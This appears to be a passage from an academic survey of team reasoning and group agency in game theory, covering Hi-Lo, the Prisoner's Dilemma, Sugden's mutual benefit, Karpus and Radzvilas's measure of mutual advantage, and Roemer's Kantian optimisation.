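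With only two outcomes, logarithmic pooling also fails, because the group's probability for each outcome lies between those of its members. If one friend chooses Thai 90% of the time and the other 60%, the group chooses Thai less than 90% of the time, so the first friend loses. If their favourites differ, both lose. Three outcomes are enough for everyone to gain, as the restaurant example shows, but for any number of members there are groups in which someone loses whatever the weights.

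These gains depend on the assumption that agents choose at random. The first friend could get a utility of −0.223 by choosing Thai every time, which is better than the pool provides. An agent that maximised its expected utility could not gain from pooling. The results therefore apply to systems that choose by sampling from a distribution, as language models often do.

Lee and colleagues also consider members that are themselves groups. For example, a person made up of a desire to work and a desire to sleep might join a team devoted to getting things done. They prove that such a team can benefit every member, including this person as a whole, but leave one of the person's parts worse off. This can happen even when the parts combine exactly into the person and the team's distribution is the same however one divides its members.

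## The argument that a group can be the unit of rational choice

In Hi-Lo, finding the group's utility function is easy. The two players get the same payoff from every joint action, so any function that increases when both payoffs increase ranks Hi-Hi first, and neither player has a reason to lie about her preferences or resent the result. But the players must still choose their actions separately, without talking. The case for treating a group as a unit of rational choice, as Gold and Sugden set it out, begins with the claim that these players cannot reason their way to Hi-Hi using ordinary game theory.

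### The argument from Hi-Lo

The argument assumes that Hi is the rational choice and not just the usual one. Nearly everyone who plays the game in experiments picks Hi. If someone picked Lo because Lo is the best response to Lo, most people would think she had missed something.

Best-response reasoning can't explain what she missed. Suppose it is common knowledge that both players are perfectly rational, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. It follows only that each picks the action with the highest expected payoff, given what she or he believes. So the row player should pick Hi if the column player is likely enough to pick Hi, and he should pick Hi if he thinks she is likely enough to. But whether to pick Hi is what she was trying to work out, so the reasoning is circular, and it works just as well for Lo. Both players prefer Hi-Hi to Lo-Lo, but each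 can choose only between Hi and Lo.

Making the players altruistic does not help either. If each values the sum of the two payoffs, the matches are worth 4 and 2 to each player and the mismatches are still worth 0, so both equilibria remain. Gold and Colman (2018) make the point for any degree of altruism in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*. Suppose each player puts a weight λ on her own payoff and 1 − λ on the other's. Because the two payoffs are equal in every cell, their weighted average equals the original payoff for any λ, and the game is unchanged.

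Gold and Sugden consider two other motives that economists have proposed. Disliking inequality gives players no reason to prefer one outcome of Hi-Lo to another, since both players get the same payoff in every outcome. Wanting to return kindness for kindness gives them no reason to leave Lo-Lo, because a player whose partner chooses Lo helps her partner most by also choosing Lo.

The proposed remedy is team reasoning, which keeps the players' values the same but changes who is choosing. If the pair is the agent, it can pick Hi-Hi directly, and each member then plays Hi. Proponents conclude that a theory in which only individuals can be agents leaves out a kind of reasoning that rational people use.

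The Prisoner's Dilemma supports this conclusion less well. As the first section showed, players who value the average of the payoffs in its table do best to cooperate whatever the other player does, so a theorist can explain cooperation by concern for others, without a group agent. Gold and Colman write that equal concern for both players turns their Prisoner's Dilemma into Hi-Lo, but this doesn't follow from their payoffs. They give a lone defector 5, mutual cooperators 3 each, mutual defectors 1 each and a lone cooperator 0. The average is 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if only one does and 1 if neither does, so cooperation is again the better choice whatever the other player does. When players value the average, mutual defection remains an equilibrium only in some versions of the game, such as the one with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0.

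The Stag Hunt is a better game to compare with Hi-Lo. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. In a version by the game theorist Robert Aumann, each gets 9 if both go for the stag. If both go for hares, each gets 7, perhaps because they chase the same one. If they split up, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter 0. Stag-stag and hare-hare are both equilibria. They remain equilibria if each hunter instead gets the average of the two payoffs, which is 9 for stag-stag, 7 for hare-hare and 4 for splitting up. With the original payoffs, a best responder has a good reason to be cautious, because going for the stag is worth it only if the other hunter will do the same with probability above 7/8. Hi-Lo gives no such reason, since Lo is no safer than Hi.

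### How the idea developed

The problem entered philosophy through ethics. In 1967 David Hodgson used Hi-Lo to compare two forms of utilitarianism, the view that the right thing to do is whatever is best for everyone. An act utilitarian does the act with the best consequences given what other people will do, while a rule utilitarian follows the rule that would have the best consequences if everyone followed it. Hodgson argued that rule utilitarianism doesn't reduce to act utilitarianism. In Hi-Lo, a rule utilitarian would play Hi. But two act utilitarians who each expect the other to play Lo will both play Lo, and neither is making a mistake by the standards of act utilitarianism. They get a worse result than they could have had, even though they have the same impartial goal.

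Donald Regan's *cooperative utilitarianism* (1980) made joint choice part of the moral principle. Under it, each agent should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to bring about the best results they can, given what the non-cooperators do. Regan still specified the goal, the good of all people, and told everyone to adopt it.

Susan Hurley lifted that restriction in 1989. She thought that some goals ought to be pursued without being any particular agent's goals. In her view, rational people should look at which units of agency, individual or group, are possible in their circumstances, decide which would be best, and ask how they can contribute to it. Her 2003 article defended the same separation between a goal and the agent who pursues it.

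Robert Sugden (from 1993) and Michael Bacharach (from 1999) brought the idea into economics and game theory but dropped the claim that reason or morality requires people to join in. Sugden holds that people may choose to reason as a team when everyone involved stands to gain, but that they aren't irrational if they don't. Both rejected Hurley's idea of a goal that belongs to no agent.

Bacharach's addition was psychological. He thought that people reason as a team when the concept "we" is part of their frame, the set of concepts they use to think about their situation. Games in which some equilibrium is worse for everyone than another available outcome tend to bring that concept to mind. Hi-Lo does so reliably. The Prisoner's Dilemma does so less often, because a player may be struck by the shared gain from cooperating or by the chance of a double-cross. Bacharach compared it to the drawing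 that can look like either a duck or a rabbit. This would explain why some people find it obvious that one should cooperate and others find it just as obvious that one should defect. (How a team reasoner should allow for players who don't see the "we" is a question for a later section.)

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert offered a different account of how a group forms. In her view, people become a "plural subject" by expressing a commitment to one another, which they are then obliged to keep. Her account resembles Bacharach's in that one person's words can lead two people to start thinking as a pair. Gold and Sugden quote notes in which Bacharach imagines one person asking another, "Would you like to dance?" Gilbert would treat the question as the first step towards a joint commitment, while Bacharach would treat it as a way of changing how the other person sees the situation.

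Sugden has since moved away from the claim that made Hi-Lo so important, that team reasoning singles out Hi-Hi. In his later work, a convention can be a team's solution if it gives every player more than they could guarantee themselves alone. In Hi-Lo, a player can guarantee an average of 2/3 by choosing Hi with probability 1/3. Lo-Lo gives each player 1, so it qualifies too. Gold and Colman set this version aside for that reason. The Hi-Lo argument therefore relies on Bacharach's theory or on Sugden's earlier one.

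### Reasoning as "I" and reasoning as "we"

Critics have suspected that team reasoning is either ordinary reasoning with unusual preferences or not reasoning at all. Gold and Sugden answer by writing out both team reasoning and individual reasoning as inferences from premises to a conclusion. In their simplest example, each person chooses between left and right.

| Individual reasoning | Team reasoning |
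|---|---|
| I must choose left or right. | We must choose one of the four pairs of actions. |
| Left leads to outcome 1 and right to outcome 2. | Left-left leads to outcome 1, and the other pairs lead to outcomes 2, 3 and 4. |
| I want outcome 1 more than outcome 2. | We want outcome 1 more than any of the others. |
| So I should choose left. | So we should choose left-left. |

An inference in logic is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Practical reasoning ends in a decision, so it needs a different test. Bacharach proposed that a way of reasoning is valid in games if it leads only to choices that tend to bring success, as measured by the payoffs. The reasoning in both columns is instrumental, meaning that it takes a goal as given and selects the option that achieves it, so it is hard to see why the inference should be valid in one column and invalid in the other.

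But the two columns seem to clash in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who reasons as an individual concludes "I should defect" and one who reasons as a team member concludes "we should not both defect". If both inferences are valid, one player could apparently accept both conclusions. Gold and Sugden reply that she can accept either set of premises but can't consistently accept both at once. Individual reasoning presupposes that she is an agent pursuing her own goals, while team reasoning presupposes that she and the other player are a single agent pursuing its goals.

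The inference pattern in the first section includes this presupposition as an explicit premise, namely that every member identifies with the group. When a single member uses the pattern, the premises about identification, the shared goal and the one best joint action must also be common knowledge in the group. If the group has only one member, the premises reduce to the claim that I am an agent with a goal, and the conclusion is ordinary individual choice, so standard decision theory is a special case of team reasoning.

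Team reasoning has an advantage in Hi-Lo because its conclusion is unconditional. A best responder can only conclude "I should pick Hi if the other player is likely enough to", and the reasoning becomes circular because the other player's choice depends in the same way on what they expect the first to do. A team reasoner starts from how the players see the situation and what they want, and needs no premise about what the other player will do. The expectation that the other player will pick Hi follows from the reasoning, since each can work out that the other has reasoned in the same way.

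Ken Binmore has called the argument for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". He argues that payoffs, by definition, represent what a player is trying to achieve, so a player who cooperates either is irrational or has different payoffs from those in the table. Gold and Sugden accept that rational agents pursue their goals effectively, but not that every goal belongs to an individual. On their reading, the table shows what each player wants if she sees herself as an individual agent, but leaves open what she wants if she sees herself as half of a pair.

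This reply is more convincing for Hi-Lo than for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, team reasoning succeeds only if success means a high value of U, since a player who knows that the other will cooperate could get 3 by defecting. Binmore can therefore fairly say that the standard has changed. In Hi-Lo, U is the same as each player's own payoff, so team reasoning also succeeds by the individual standard. Sugden's more cautious 2003 version presents team reasoning as a consistent set of rules that many people endorse, and leaves open whether those rules are valid.

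### Other routes to Hi

Group agents would be unnecessary if individual reasoning could reach Hi with a small addition. The most direct addition is John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's payoff dominance axiom, under which rational players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone than all the others, if there is one. This gives Hi-Hi, but only by assuming what needed explaining, and Harsanyi and Selten saw the axiom as a temporary measure.

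Harsanyi later gave up the axiom because of Aumann's argument about the Stag Hunt. Aumann argued that agreeing to go for the stag would give the hunters no new reason to do so, because a hunter's promise is no evidence of what she will do. Each hunter wants the other to go for the stag regardless of her own plans. If she is going for the stag too, the other's choice of the stag raises her payoff from 0 to 9, and if she is secretly going for a hare, it raises her payoff from 7 to 8. She would therefore promise to go for the stag in either case.

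Aumann's argument doesn't apply to Hi-Lo. A player who intended to pick Lo would want the other to pick Lo as well, so she would have no reason to promise Hi. One could therefore drop payoff dominance for the Stag Hunt and keep it for Hi-Lo, where it gives the right answer, but the players would still need a reason to expect each other to follow it. Team reasoning has a similar drawback because it adds the unit of agency as a new basic element, as Gold and Colman acknowledge. But it covers more cases. It can lead to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which no rule for choosing among equilibria can do, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium there.

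Another suggestion is that Hi-Hi stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people are very good at coordinating on whatever is most conspicuous, and the highest payoff in the table is conspicuous. Gilbert replies that a conspicuous combination gives me a reason to do my part only if I can expect the other player to do his. The same is true for him, so the reasoning is still circular.

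Alternatively, a player who has no idea what the other will do might give Hi and Lo a probability of ½ each. Hi is then worth ½ × 2 = 1 and Lo is worth ½ × 1 = ½, so she picks Hi. But the other player can follow the same reasoning. If it is sound, he knows that she will pick Hi and is certain to pick Hi himself, so the probability of ½ was wrong. Hi is even better against a player who is certain to pick it, but this argument for picking it fails because it depends on a probability that neither player can still believe after both have followed the reasoning through.

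Theories of limited-depth reasoning avoid this problem by assuming that people stop reasoning after a few steps. A level-0 player picks at random or by a rule of thumb, a level-1 player responds to level 0, a level-2 player responds to level 1, and so on. If level 0 picks at random, level 1 picks Hi by the calculation above, and so does every higher level. Experiments suggest that most people reason at level 1 or 2, so these theories are a serious rival explanation of what people do.

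Level-k theory has two weaknesses as an account of why Hi is rational. First, as Gold and Colman point out, each player treats the level below as a fixed fact instead of as a rational opponent, and the players' beliefs about one another will often be false. Second, the result depends on what level 0 does. If something about the label draws level-0 players to Lo more than two-thirds of the time, level 1 should pick Lo, and so should every higher level. Both players could then reason flawlessly from that starting point and get 1 each instead of 2.

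In other proposals, players imagine some connection between their choices. In social projection, people expect others to choose as they do, so choosing Hi seems to bring 2 and choosing Lo seems to bring 1. Most decision theorists reject this as a reason for acting, because one player's choice may be evidence about the other's but doesn't cause it. In Stackelberg reasoning, each player acts as if the other could foresee her choice and respond to it. Each therefore chooses Hi, and when both reason this way, their expectations turn out to be correct. But players can reason this way without believing that anyone can foresee their choices, so they still need a reason to act as if it were true.

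In virtual bargaining, each player asks what they would agree on if they could talk. Gold and Colman object by citing the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". A similar objection could be raised against team reasoning, since the members haven't agreed on anything either. Its defenders can reply that the group identification in their premises has to be real. The fact that two people would have thought as a team under other circumstances gives them no reason to play Hi.

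### A payoff for doing one's part

Gold and Sugden say that existing theories of motivation fail in Hi-Lo. They also doubt that any change to the payoffs could credibly make Hi-Hi the only solution. Such a change is mathematically possible, but it requires strange payoffs.

To rule out Lo for the row player, the new payoffs must make her prefer Hi to Lo even when the column player picks Lo. She must therefore prefer a mismatch, where both players get nothing, to Lo-Lo, where both get 1. No weighting of the two original payoffs can produce this preference and also keep Hi-Hi as an equilibrium. If she puts weight v on her own payoff and w on the other's, an outcome that pays both players m is worth (v + w)m to her. If v + w is positive, she prefers Lo-Lo to the mismatch. If it is negative, she also prefers the mismatch to Hi-Hi, so Hi-Hi is no longer an equilibrium. If it is zero, she is indifferent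 among all the outcomes.

Now suppose each player cares about what she takes part in, so she gets a payoff of 1 for picking Hi and 0 for picking Lo, whatever the other player does. Hi is then the best response to either choice, and Hi-Hi is the only equilibrium. The same method works in any game where the group has exactly one best joint action. If each member gets 1 for doing her part in that action and 0 for doing anything else, best-response reasoning leads to the same actions as team reasoning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it leads to mutual cooperation if the group ranks that highest.

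The two approaches can therefore account for the same behaviour, and someone who insists that only individuals choose can keep that view. But the new payoffs can't be written down until somebody has worked out which joint action is best for the group, so they still derive from the group's utility. The motive to take part must also be present only in the right circumstances. A player who always gets 1 for Hi will pick it even when she is certain that the other will pick Lo, although both then get nothing under the original payoffs. The team reasoner in Gold and Sugden's basic version would draw no conclusion here, because her premises require common knowledge that both players identify with the group. An individual reasoner would match her only if the taste for taking part disappeared whenever that common knowledge was absent.

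Neither drawback is a refutation. People do sometimes vote, sing in choirs or turn up to clear a footpath because they want to be part of what the group is doing, and a utility function can represent that motive. But defenders of the individual-first approach usually argued that familiar motives such as altruism, fairness and reciprocity would be enough, and in Hi-Lo they are not.

### Whether anyone has a reason to identify with a group

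So far, the argument establishes only that if two players identify with their group, it is rational for them to pick Hi. The philosopher Katharine Browne has asked why anyone should team reason in the first place. The inference itself provides no answer, because group identification is one of its premises.

Two team reasoners get 2 each in Hi-Lo and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where best responders may get 1, but much of the benefit to each player comes from what the other does. If the row player is sure that the column player will pick Hi, her best response is also Hi, and she gets 2 without team reasoning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, she gets 3 by defecting if the column player is certain to cooperate. An individual therefore has a reason to want other people to reason as a team, and perhaps to want them to believe that she does, but neither is a reason to do it herself.

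Bacharach and Sugden would both say that the request for such a reason is misplaced. For Bacharach, an agent always evaluates her options from within some frame, so she cannot stand outside all frames and pick the most useful one. For Sugden, she can choose whether to identify with a group, but she has no neutral goal by which to judge that choice. She must judge it either by her own goals, which already takes the individual as the unit, or by the group's goals, which assumes she has already identified with the group.

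Hurley thought a theory of rational choice should be able to say which unit is best. Her later remark that a group may bring about results I prefer to any I could achieve alone suggests that my own preferences should decide this. Gold and Colman reply that this gives the individual a privilege that needs defending. One possible defence is that individuals are the ones who make choices. But a person makes each choice at a particular moment, and her preferences may change from one moment to the next. In the evening she sets the alarm for six because she wants to go running, and at six she switches it off because she wants to sleep. Game theorists can model her as a series of momentary selves with conflicting aims. If whatever does the choosing had the right to set the standard, that right would belong to each momentary self and not to the person. Most people don't accept that, and think the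 person's plans over time should carry weight.

The comparison weakens the case for the individual as the unit of choice, but it doesn't show that anyone ought to think as a group. Gold and Colman conclude that instrumental rationality probably can't provide a reason to do so, because it concerns how to reach given ends, while choosing a unit of agency partly determines which ends are given. They expect the reasons to come from ethics, for example from what makes a life or a long-term project worthwhile. Team reasoning is no worse off here than best-response reasoning, since that doesn't show that anyone ought to think as an individual either. Because of this limit, the Hi-Lo argument can't persuade someone who has no interest in being part of the group.

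### Values that a group gives its members

In the post *distributed vs centralized agents*, Richard Ngo contrasts two kinds of agent by how independent their parts are. Expected-utility theory describes centralised agents. Distributed agents consist of largely autonomous subagents, which makes them less efficient but better at coping with situations that nobody foresaw. Ngo argues that game theory is badly suited to studying group agents because it assumes that each member's strategy follows from that member's own ultimate goals. In practice, he says, groups instil rules of thumb and ethical values in their members, for example through rewards, and these allow the members to work together.

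Ngo's example is the honesty box, used in small towns to sell goods from an unattended stall. The buyers and the seller may want different things, but they can trust each other because they share what Ngo calls procedural values, such as not stealing. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on decision theory, replied that this needs no new concept, because honesty can be an ordinary equilibrium. A thief has a small chance of being seen, and the damage to their reputation would far outweigh the value of a free item. If the item is worth $3, a 1% chance of losing a reputation worth $1,000 costs the thief $10 on average.

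Dai saw a gap in this explanation, since people might still pay when everyone else is away on holiday and nobody could see them. He suggested that they follow a stored rule because working out the best strategy every time takes too much effort, and he doubted that such habits would matter much when the stakes are high. Ngo objected to the word "stored" because, he argued, the group had trained the honest buyer to follow the rule and she had never worked it out for herself.

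Dai's account explains well why honesty lasts in a town that already has it, but less well why a town has it at all. A thief loses her reputation only if her neighbours think badly of thieves, and a town where everyone steals and nobody minds could also be in equilibrium. This is the Hi-Lo problem with more people. Ngo's account at least offers a way one equilibrium might arise instead of the other. Game theory can represent the result by giving honest people a payoff for honesty, but the process that gave them that payoff is outside the game.

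The two also disagreed about whether common goals are enough. Dai had first suggested that agents with the same values could coordinate much more easily, since none would have a reason to lie or to gain at the others' expense. Ngo had offered the case of citizens who all hate a dictator but can't act together to remove him. Dai answered that such citizens don't really share values, because each would rather let someone else take the risk. He meant two AI systems with the same utility function over states of the world and the same initial beliefs. Ngo replied that even these systems might not be certain that they shared values. Each would then prefer to hold resources itself rather than trust the other with them, which would recreate something like a Prisoner's Dilemma.

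Hi-Lo supports part of Ngo's reply even when the players know they have identical goals, because Lo-Lo is still an equilibrium. Dai is right that they have no reason to deceive each other, so a single message would probably get them to Hi-Hi. If they can't communicate, a group could have trained them both to value doing their part. This would give each of them the payoff of 1 for Hi and 0 for Lo that looked so strange as an individual motive. Such training could explain why they pick Hi, but a member who wondered whether she should keep following it would still be asking Browne's question.

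## Where a team's utility function comes from

In group-first theory, a team starts from a joint utility U. In Hi-Lo, U is the payoff that both players share. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it was the average of the two payoffs, which is Harsanyi's weighted sum with equal weights. But if a team has to average its members' payoffs before it can ask what is best for the team, then group-first theory also requires weighing one person's gains against another's, and this step is easier to overlook because it comes at the start.

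### Bacharach's team utility

Michael Bacharach thought that a team, like an individual, has a utility function over joint actions. Natalie Gold reports in *Team Reasoning: Controversies and Open Research Questions* that his minimum requirement was the Pareto condition, which says that an outcome that is better for someone and worse for no one must have a higher team utility. This is enough to rank the best outcome first in Hi-Lo, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it doesn't rank mutual cooperation above the outcomes where only one player defects. To rank mutual cooperation first, Gold (2014), in *Team reasoning and cooperation*, also assumes that the team treats the players alike and that a lone defection is worse for the pair than mutual cooperation.

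Bacharach hypothesized that, as a matter of psychology, when members' interests conflict and they know nothing about each other beyond the payoff table, their team utility will follow principles of fairness like those behind Nash's bargaining rule, which multiplies the players' gains. Many later papers instead use the average of the members' payoffs. Gold notes that one attraction of the average is that it can explain why a member might sacrifice herself for the rest of the team.

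Jurgis Karpus and Mantas Radzvilas regard this as a fault. In *Team Reasoning and a Rank-Based Function of Team's Interests* (2014), they change one number in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the row player gets 5 for defecting alone.

| Unequal Prisoner's Dilemma | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The total payoff is now 5 if only the row player defects and 4 if both cooperate. A team that maximises the average therefore needs the column player to cooperate and get 0, although she could guarantee herself 1 by defecting. Karpus and Radzvilas doubt that anyone would join a team on those terms, especially with a stranger in a one-off game. They accept that people make sacrifices for those they love, but they think the payoffs should already include such concern.

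### Sugden's mutual benefit

Robert Sugden avoids the problem by not giving the team a utility function. In *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit* (2014), he argues that any function that assigns a value to every joint action, across more than a narrow class of games, has to compare the members' payoffs. A team that maximises such a function may ask some members to lose so that others can gain more. He thinks people who cooperate usually intend instead that each of them should benefit.

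His replacement is the mutually beneficial practice. In a two-player game, this is a joint action that gives each player more than her maximin payoff, which is the most she can guarantee herself whatever the other player does. The test compares each player's payoff only with her own maximin payoff, so the units don't matter.

In Sugden's Trust Game, player A can hold, which leaves both players with 0, or send, which hands control to B. If A sends, B can keep, which gives A −1 and B 5, or return, which gives each of them 2. Each player can guarantee 0 and no more. The only mutually beneficial practice is for A to send and B to return. A team that maximised the total payoff, however, would be indifferent between B keeping and B returning, because the total is 4 either way.

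With three or more players, Sugden adds a condition that excludes free riders. Suppose three drivers' cars are stuck in a snowdrift, and digging out one car frees them all. Each driver gains 4 from getting out, and digging takes away 6 in total, split equally among the diggers. If all three dig, each gets 4 − 2 = 2. If only two dig, they get 4 − 3 = 1 each and the third driver gets 4. All three then do better than the 0 they could guarantee by waiting, but the two diggers gain nothing from the third driver's part in the arrangement, because they would get at least 1 each whatever he did. Sugden requires every subgroup to gain from the others doing their part, so only the arrangement in which all three dig qualifies. The total payoff is 12 − 6 = 6 whenever at least one driver digs, so again it can't be used to tell these arrangements apart.

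Because Sugden's test avoids comparisons, it doesn't rank the practices that pass it, so it can't single out Hi-Hi in Hi-Lo. Sugden accepts this limitation and thinks it is realistic. For example, drivers on a national road network follow informal rules about who gives way to whom, and everyone gains from them, even if traffic engineers could design slightly better ones. The test also doesn't limit how unequally the members share the gains, as long as everyone gets something.

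### A measure of mutual advantage

Karpus and Radzvilas (2017), in *Team Reasoning and a Measure of Mutual Advantage in Games*, keep Sugden's idea but add a ranking. They define the mutual advantage of a joint action a as

M(a) = minimum over all members i of (uᵢ(a) − rᵢ) / (mᵢ − rᵢ).

Here mᵢ is the best payoff that member i can get anywhere in the game, and rᵢ is the reference point for measuring i's gains. The fraction is i's gain over rᵢ as a share of the largest gain i could get, and M is the smallest of these shares among the members. The team chooses the joint action with the highest M, provided that everyone gets at least their maximin payoff.

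In their examples, Karpus and Radzvilas set rᵢ to the worst payoff player i could get if everyone played only actions that best-response reasoning can justify. In the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, only D-D meets this condition, so the reference point is 1 for both players. The best payoffs are 5 for the row player and 3 for the column player.

| Row-column | Payoffs | Row's share | Column's share | M | Total payoff |
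|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-C | 2, 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 4 |
| D-D | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C-D | 0, 3 | −1/4 | 1 | −1/4 | 3 |
| D-C | 5, 0 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 5 |

Among pure-strategy outcomes, C-C has the highest M, although D-C has the highest total. If the players can randomise, M is higher when the column player always cooperates and the row player defects one time in seven. Their expected payoffs are then about 2.43 and 1.71, and each has covered 5/14 of the distance.

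Tripling the row player's payoffs changes none of these shares, so the team doesn't have to know whose stakes are higher. Karpus and Radzvilas concede that the measure still makes one comparison between people, because it treats a given share of the row player's distance as equal to the same share of the column player's. They think this is acceptable because anyone who knows the players' preferences can find the reference points and best payoffs without knowing how happy the players are. The method resembles relative utilitarianism, which also rescales each person's utilities, but it uses the smallest share instead of the sum.

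The result can depend heavily on the reference point. In one of their examples, one joint action gives the row player 9 and the column player 10, and another gives them 10 and 1. If the reference point is 0 for both players, the first has an M of 0.9 and the second has an M of 0.1. But the row player can guarantee herself 9 in this game, and the column player can guarantee only 0 with a pure strategy. If these maximin payoffs are the reference points, the first joint action gives the row player no advantage, so its M is 0, while the second's M is still 0.1. The team would then choose the second, which gives the row player 1 more than the first and the column player 9 less.

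A member who doesn't care how the game ends causes a different problem, because her best payoff equals her reference point and the formula divides by zero. Karpus and Radzvilas conclude that nothing is mutually advantageous for a group that includes her. The footpath club from the first section consists entirely of such people, because none of its members benefits from the path. On Sugden's account and on this one, the club has nothing to pursue unless the members' payoffs include their attachment to it.

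M can also leave ties. Suppose two players gain only by matching, and can match in three ways, two that pay each player 10 and one that pays 9. The two best matches both have an M of 1. Players who can't tell those two apart will match only half the time if they aim for one of them, and so get 5 on average, so they should probably aim for the 9. One could allow for this by dividing M by the number of outcomes that look alike, which gives 0.5 for each of the best matches and 0.9 for the other. Karpus and Radzvilas see advantages in keeping an outcome's value separate from the difficulty of coordinating on it, because a star printed beside one of the best options might solve the players' problem without changing what either of them wants.

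### The arbitrariness objection

Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, objects that Bacharach's theory is too permissive because, for any Pareto optimal joint action, some team utility satisfies the Pareto condition and recommends that action.

We can make any Pareto optimal joint action the best one for the team. We first set the team's utility for each joint action to the total of its payoffs, then raise the utility of the chosen action until it is the highest. This would violate the Pareto condition only if another joint action were better for someone and worse for no one, which Pareto optimality rules out. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, C-C has the highest total, at 4. The outcome where only the column player defects has a total of 3. If we raise the team's utility for that outcome to 5, the good of the team requires the row player to cooperate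 while the column player defects.

The objection doesn't apply to Hi-Lo, where only Hi-Hi is Pareto optimal, but it weakens team reasoning as an explanation of what people do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who can choose U after watching the players could explain three of the four outcomes as the result of team reasoning, and the fourth by saying that the players hadn't identified with the group.

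Requiring the team to treat similar players alike would answer much of this. Nothing distinguishes the two players in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, so such a team is indifferent between the two lopsided outcomes. If it also maximises expected utility, it values an even chance of either outcome the same as each outcome for certain. That even chance gives each player an average of 1.5, and both would rather have the 2 they get from C-C. By the Pareto condition, the team then prefers C-C too and ranks it first.

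Istrate builds in symmetry by having all the players follow the same program, so a lopsided outcome can arise only through an even lottery. This symmetry doesn't always leave the team only one outcome to choose. If a lone defector gets 4 instead of 3, the lottery is worth 2 to each player, the same as C-C, and the team can choose either one or any mixture of them.

Symmetry doesn't help in the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, because the players are not alike. For such games, the theorist has to fix one rule for turning payoffs into a team utility and use it in every game. It is also reasonable to require that the choice of units not affect the result. Nash's rule and Karpus and Radzvilas's measure of mutual advantage both meet these requirements, but they can favour different outcomes. Suppose two players can reach payoffs of 10 and 2, 2 and 10, 4 and 4, or 0 and 0. If gains are measured from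 0, their product is 20 for either unequal outcome and 16 for 4 and 4, so Nash's rule favours an unequal outcome. The smaller of the two players' shares of their best payoffs is 0.2 for the unequal outcomes and 0.4 for 4 and 4, so the measure of mutual advantage favours 4 and 4. Even if the team doesn't compare units, it has to take a position on how much one member should give up for another.

### Choosing what you would want everyone to choose

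The economist John Roemer's theory of cooperation doesn't need a team utility. In what he calls Kantian optimisation, each agent picks the action it would want all agents to take. The name comes from Kant's principle that you should act only on a maxim you could will to become a universal law, although Roemer recognises that the connection is loose.

As Istrate presents the formal definition, a joint action (x₁, …, xₙ) is a Kantian equilibrium if no agent would prefer everyone to change their action in the same way:

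Vᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ≥ Vᵢ(φ(r, x₁), …, φ(r, xₙ)) for every agent i and every r.

Vᵢ is agent i's own payoff, and φ(r, x) is the action that results from applying the change r to x. If the actions are quantities, such as hours of work, the change could add r to everyone's hours or multiply them by r. If the actions are options such as C and D, everyone switches to the same option. C-C is a Kantian equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma because if both players switched to D, each one's payoff would fall from 2 to 1. A Nash equilibrium only requires that no agent can gain by changing its own action alone.

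No agent needs to compare its payoffs with anyone else's. But the reasoning looks odd, because one player's choice doesn't make the other player choose the same thing. The philosopher Jon Elster has called this reasoning a form of magical thinking. Istrate replies that people do reason this way, whether or not they should, and cites experiments in which people judged whether an action was wrong by asking what would happen if everyone did it.

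The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull allow agents to do this to a degree. For two players in a symmetric game, where x is the agent's own action and y is the other's, the agent maximises

(1 − k)·π(x, y) + k·π(x, x).

The first term contains the actual payoff, and the second contains the payoff the agent would get if both players chose x. The weight k runs from 0, for an ordinary best responder, to 1, for a full Kantian. Alger and Weibull showed that evolution can favour agents with an intermediate k that matches how strongly agents tend to meet others like themselves.

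With the standard tables, a player's values are as follows.

| Own action | Other picks C | Other picks D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 2k |
| D | 3 − 2k | 1 |

| Own action | Other picks Hi | Other picks Lo |
|---|---|---|
| Hi | 2 | 2k |
| Lo | k | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating beats defecting against a cooperator if 2 > 3 − 2k, and against a defector if 2k > 1. Both conditions reduce to k > 1/2, so above that value cooperating is better whatever the other player does. The formula therefore doesn't support Istrate's claim that such an agent behaves like a self-interested one in this game unless k is exactly 1.

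In Hi-Lo, Lo is a best response to Lo only if 1 is at least 2k, so when k exceeds 1/2, Lo-Lo is no longer an equilibrium and Hi is better against either choice. No weighting of the two players' actual payoffs could remove Lo-Lo and keep Hi-Hi. The Kantian term can because it depends only on the agent's own action, adding 2k for Hi and k for Lo. It works much like the payoff for doing one's part in the previous section, but nobody has to identify the best joint action first. It has the same drawback, since a player with k above 1/2 will pick Hi even when she is certain the other will pick Lo.

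The threshold of 1/2 depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector gets 10, mutual cooperators 8, mutual defectors 6 and a lone cooperator 0, cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator when k is above 1/2, but the better reply to a defector only when k is above 3/4. Between those values, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, as in the Stag Hunt.

The method can fail when the players differ. Suppose two friends would each like company at a concert, but one prefers Stravinsky and the other prefers Bach. If both hear Bach, the Bach fan gets 3 and the Stravinsky fan gets 2. If both hear Stravinsky, these payoffs are reversed. Each picks the concert they want both to attend, so they go to different ones and get only 1 each. No pure joint action meets Roemer's definition here if the allowed changes are for both friends to switch to the same concert. A team could choose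 either concert, or toss a coin to decide, which would give each friend 2.5 on average. Istrate extends the Kantian approach to include shared coin tosses, but only for games whose Pareto optimal outcomes treat the players symmetrically overall.

In other games the agents have different options. Player A in the Trust Game can hold or send, and B can keep or return, so A can't sensibly ask what would happen if everyone sent. One could describe both sending and returning as, say, "behaving honourably", but someone would have to decide which descriptions count. That decision could be as arbitrary as the choice of a team utility, which at least applies to joint actions of any kind.

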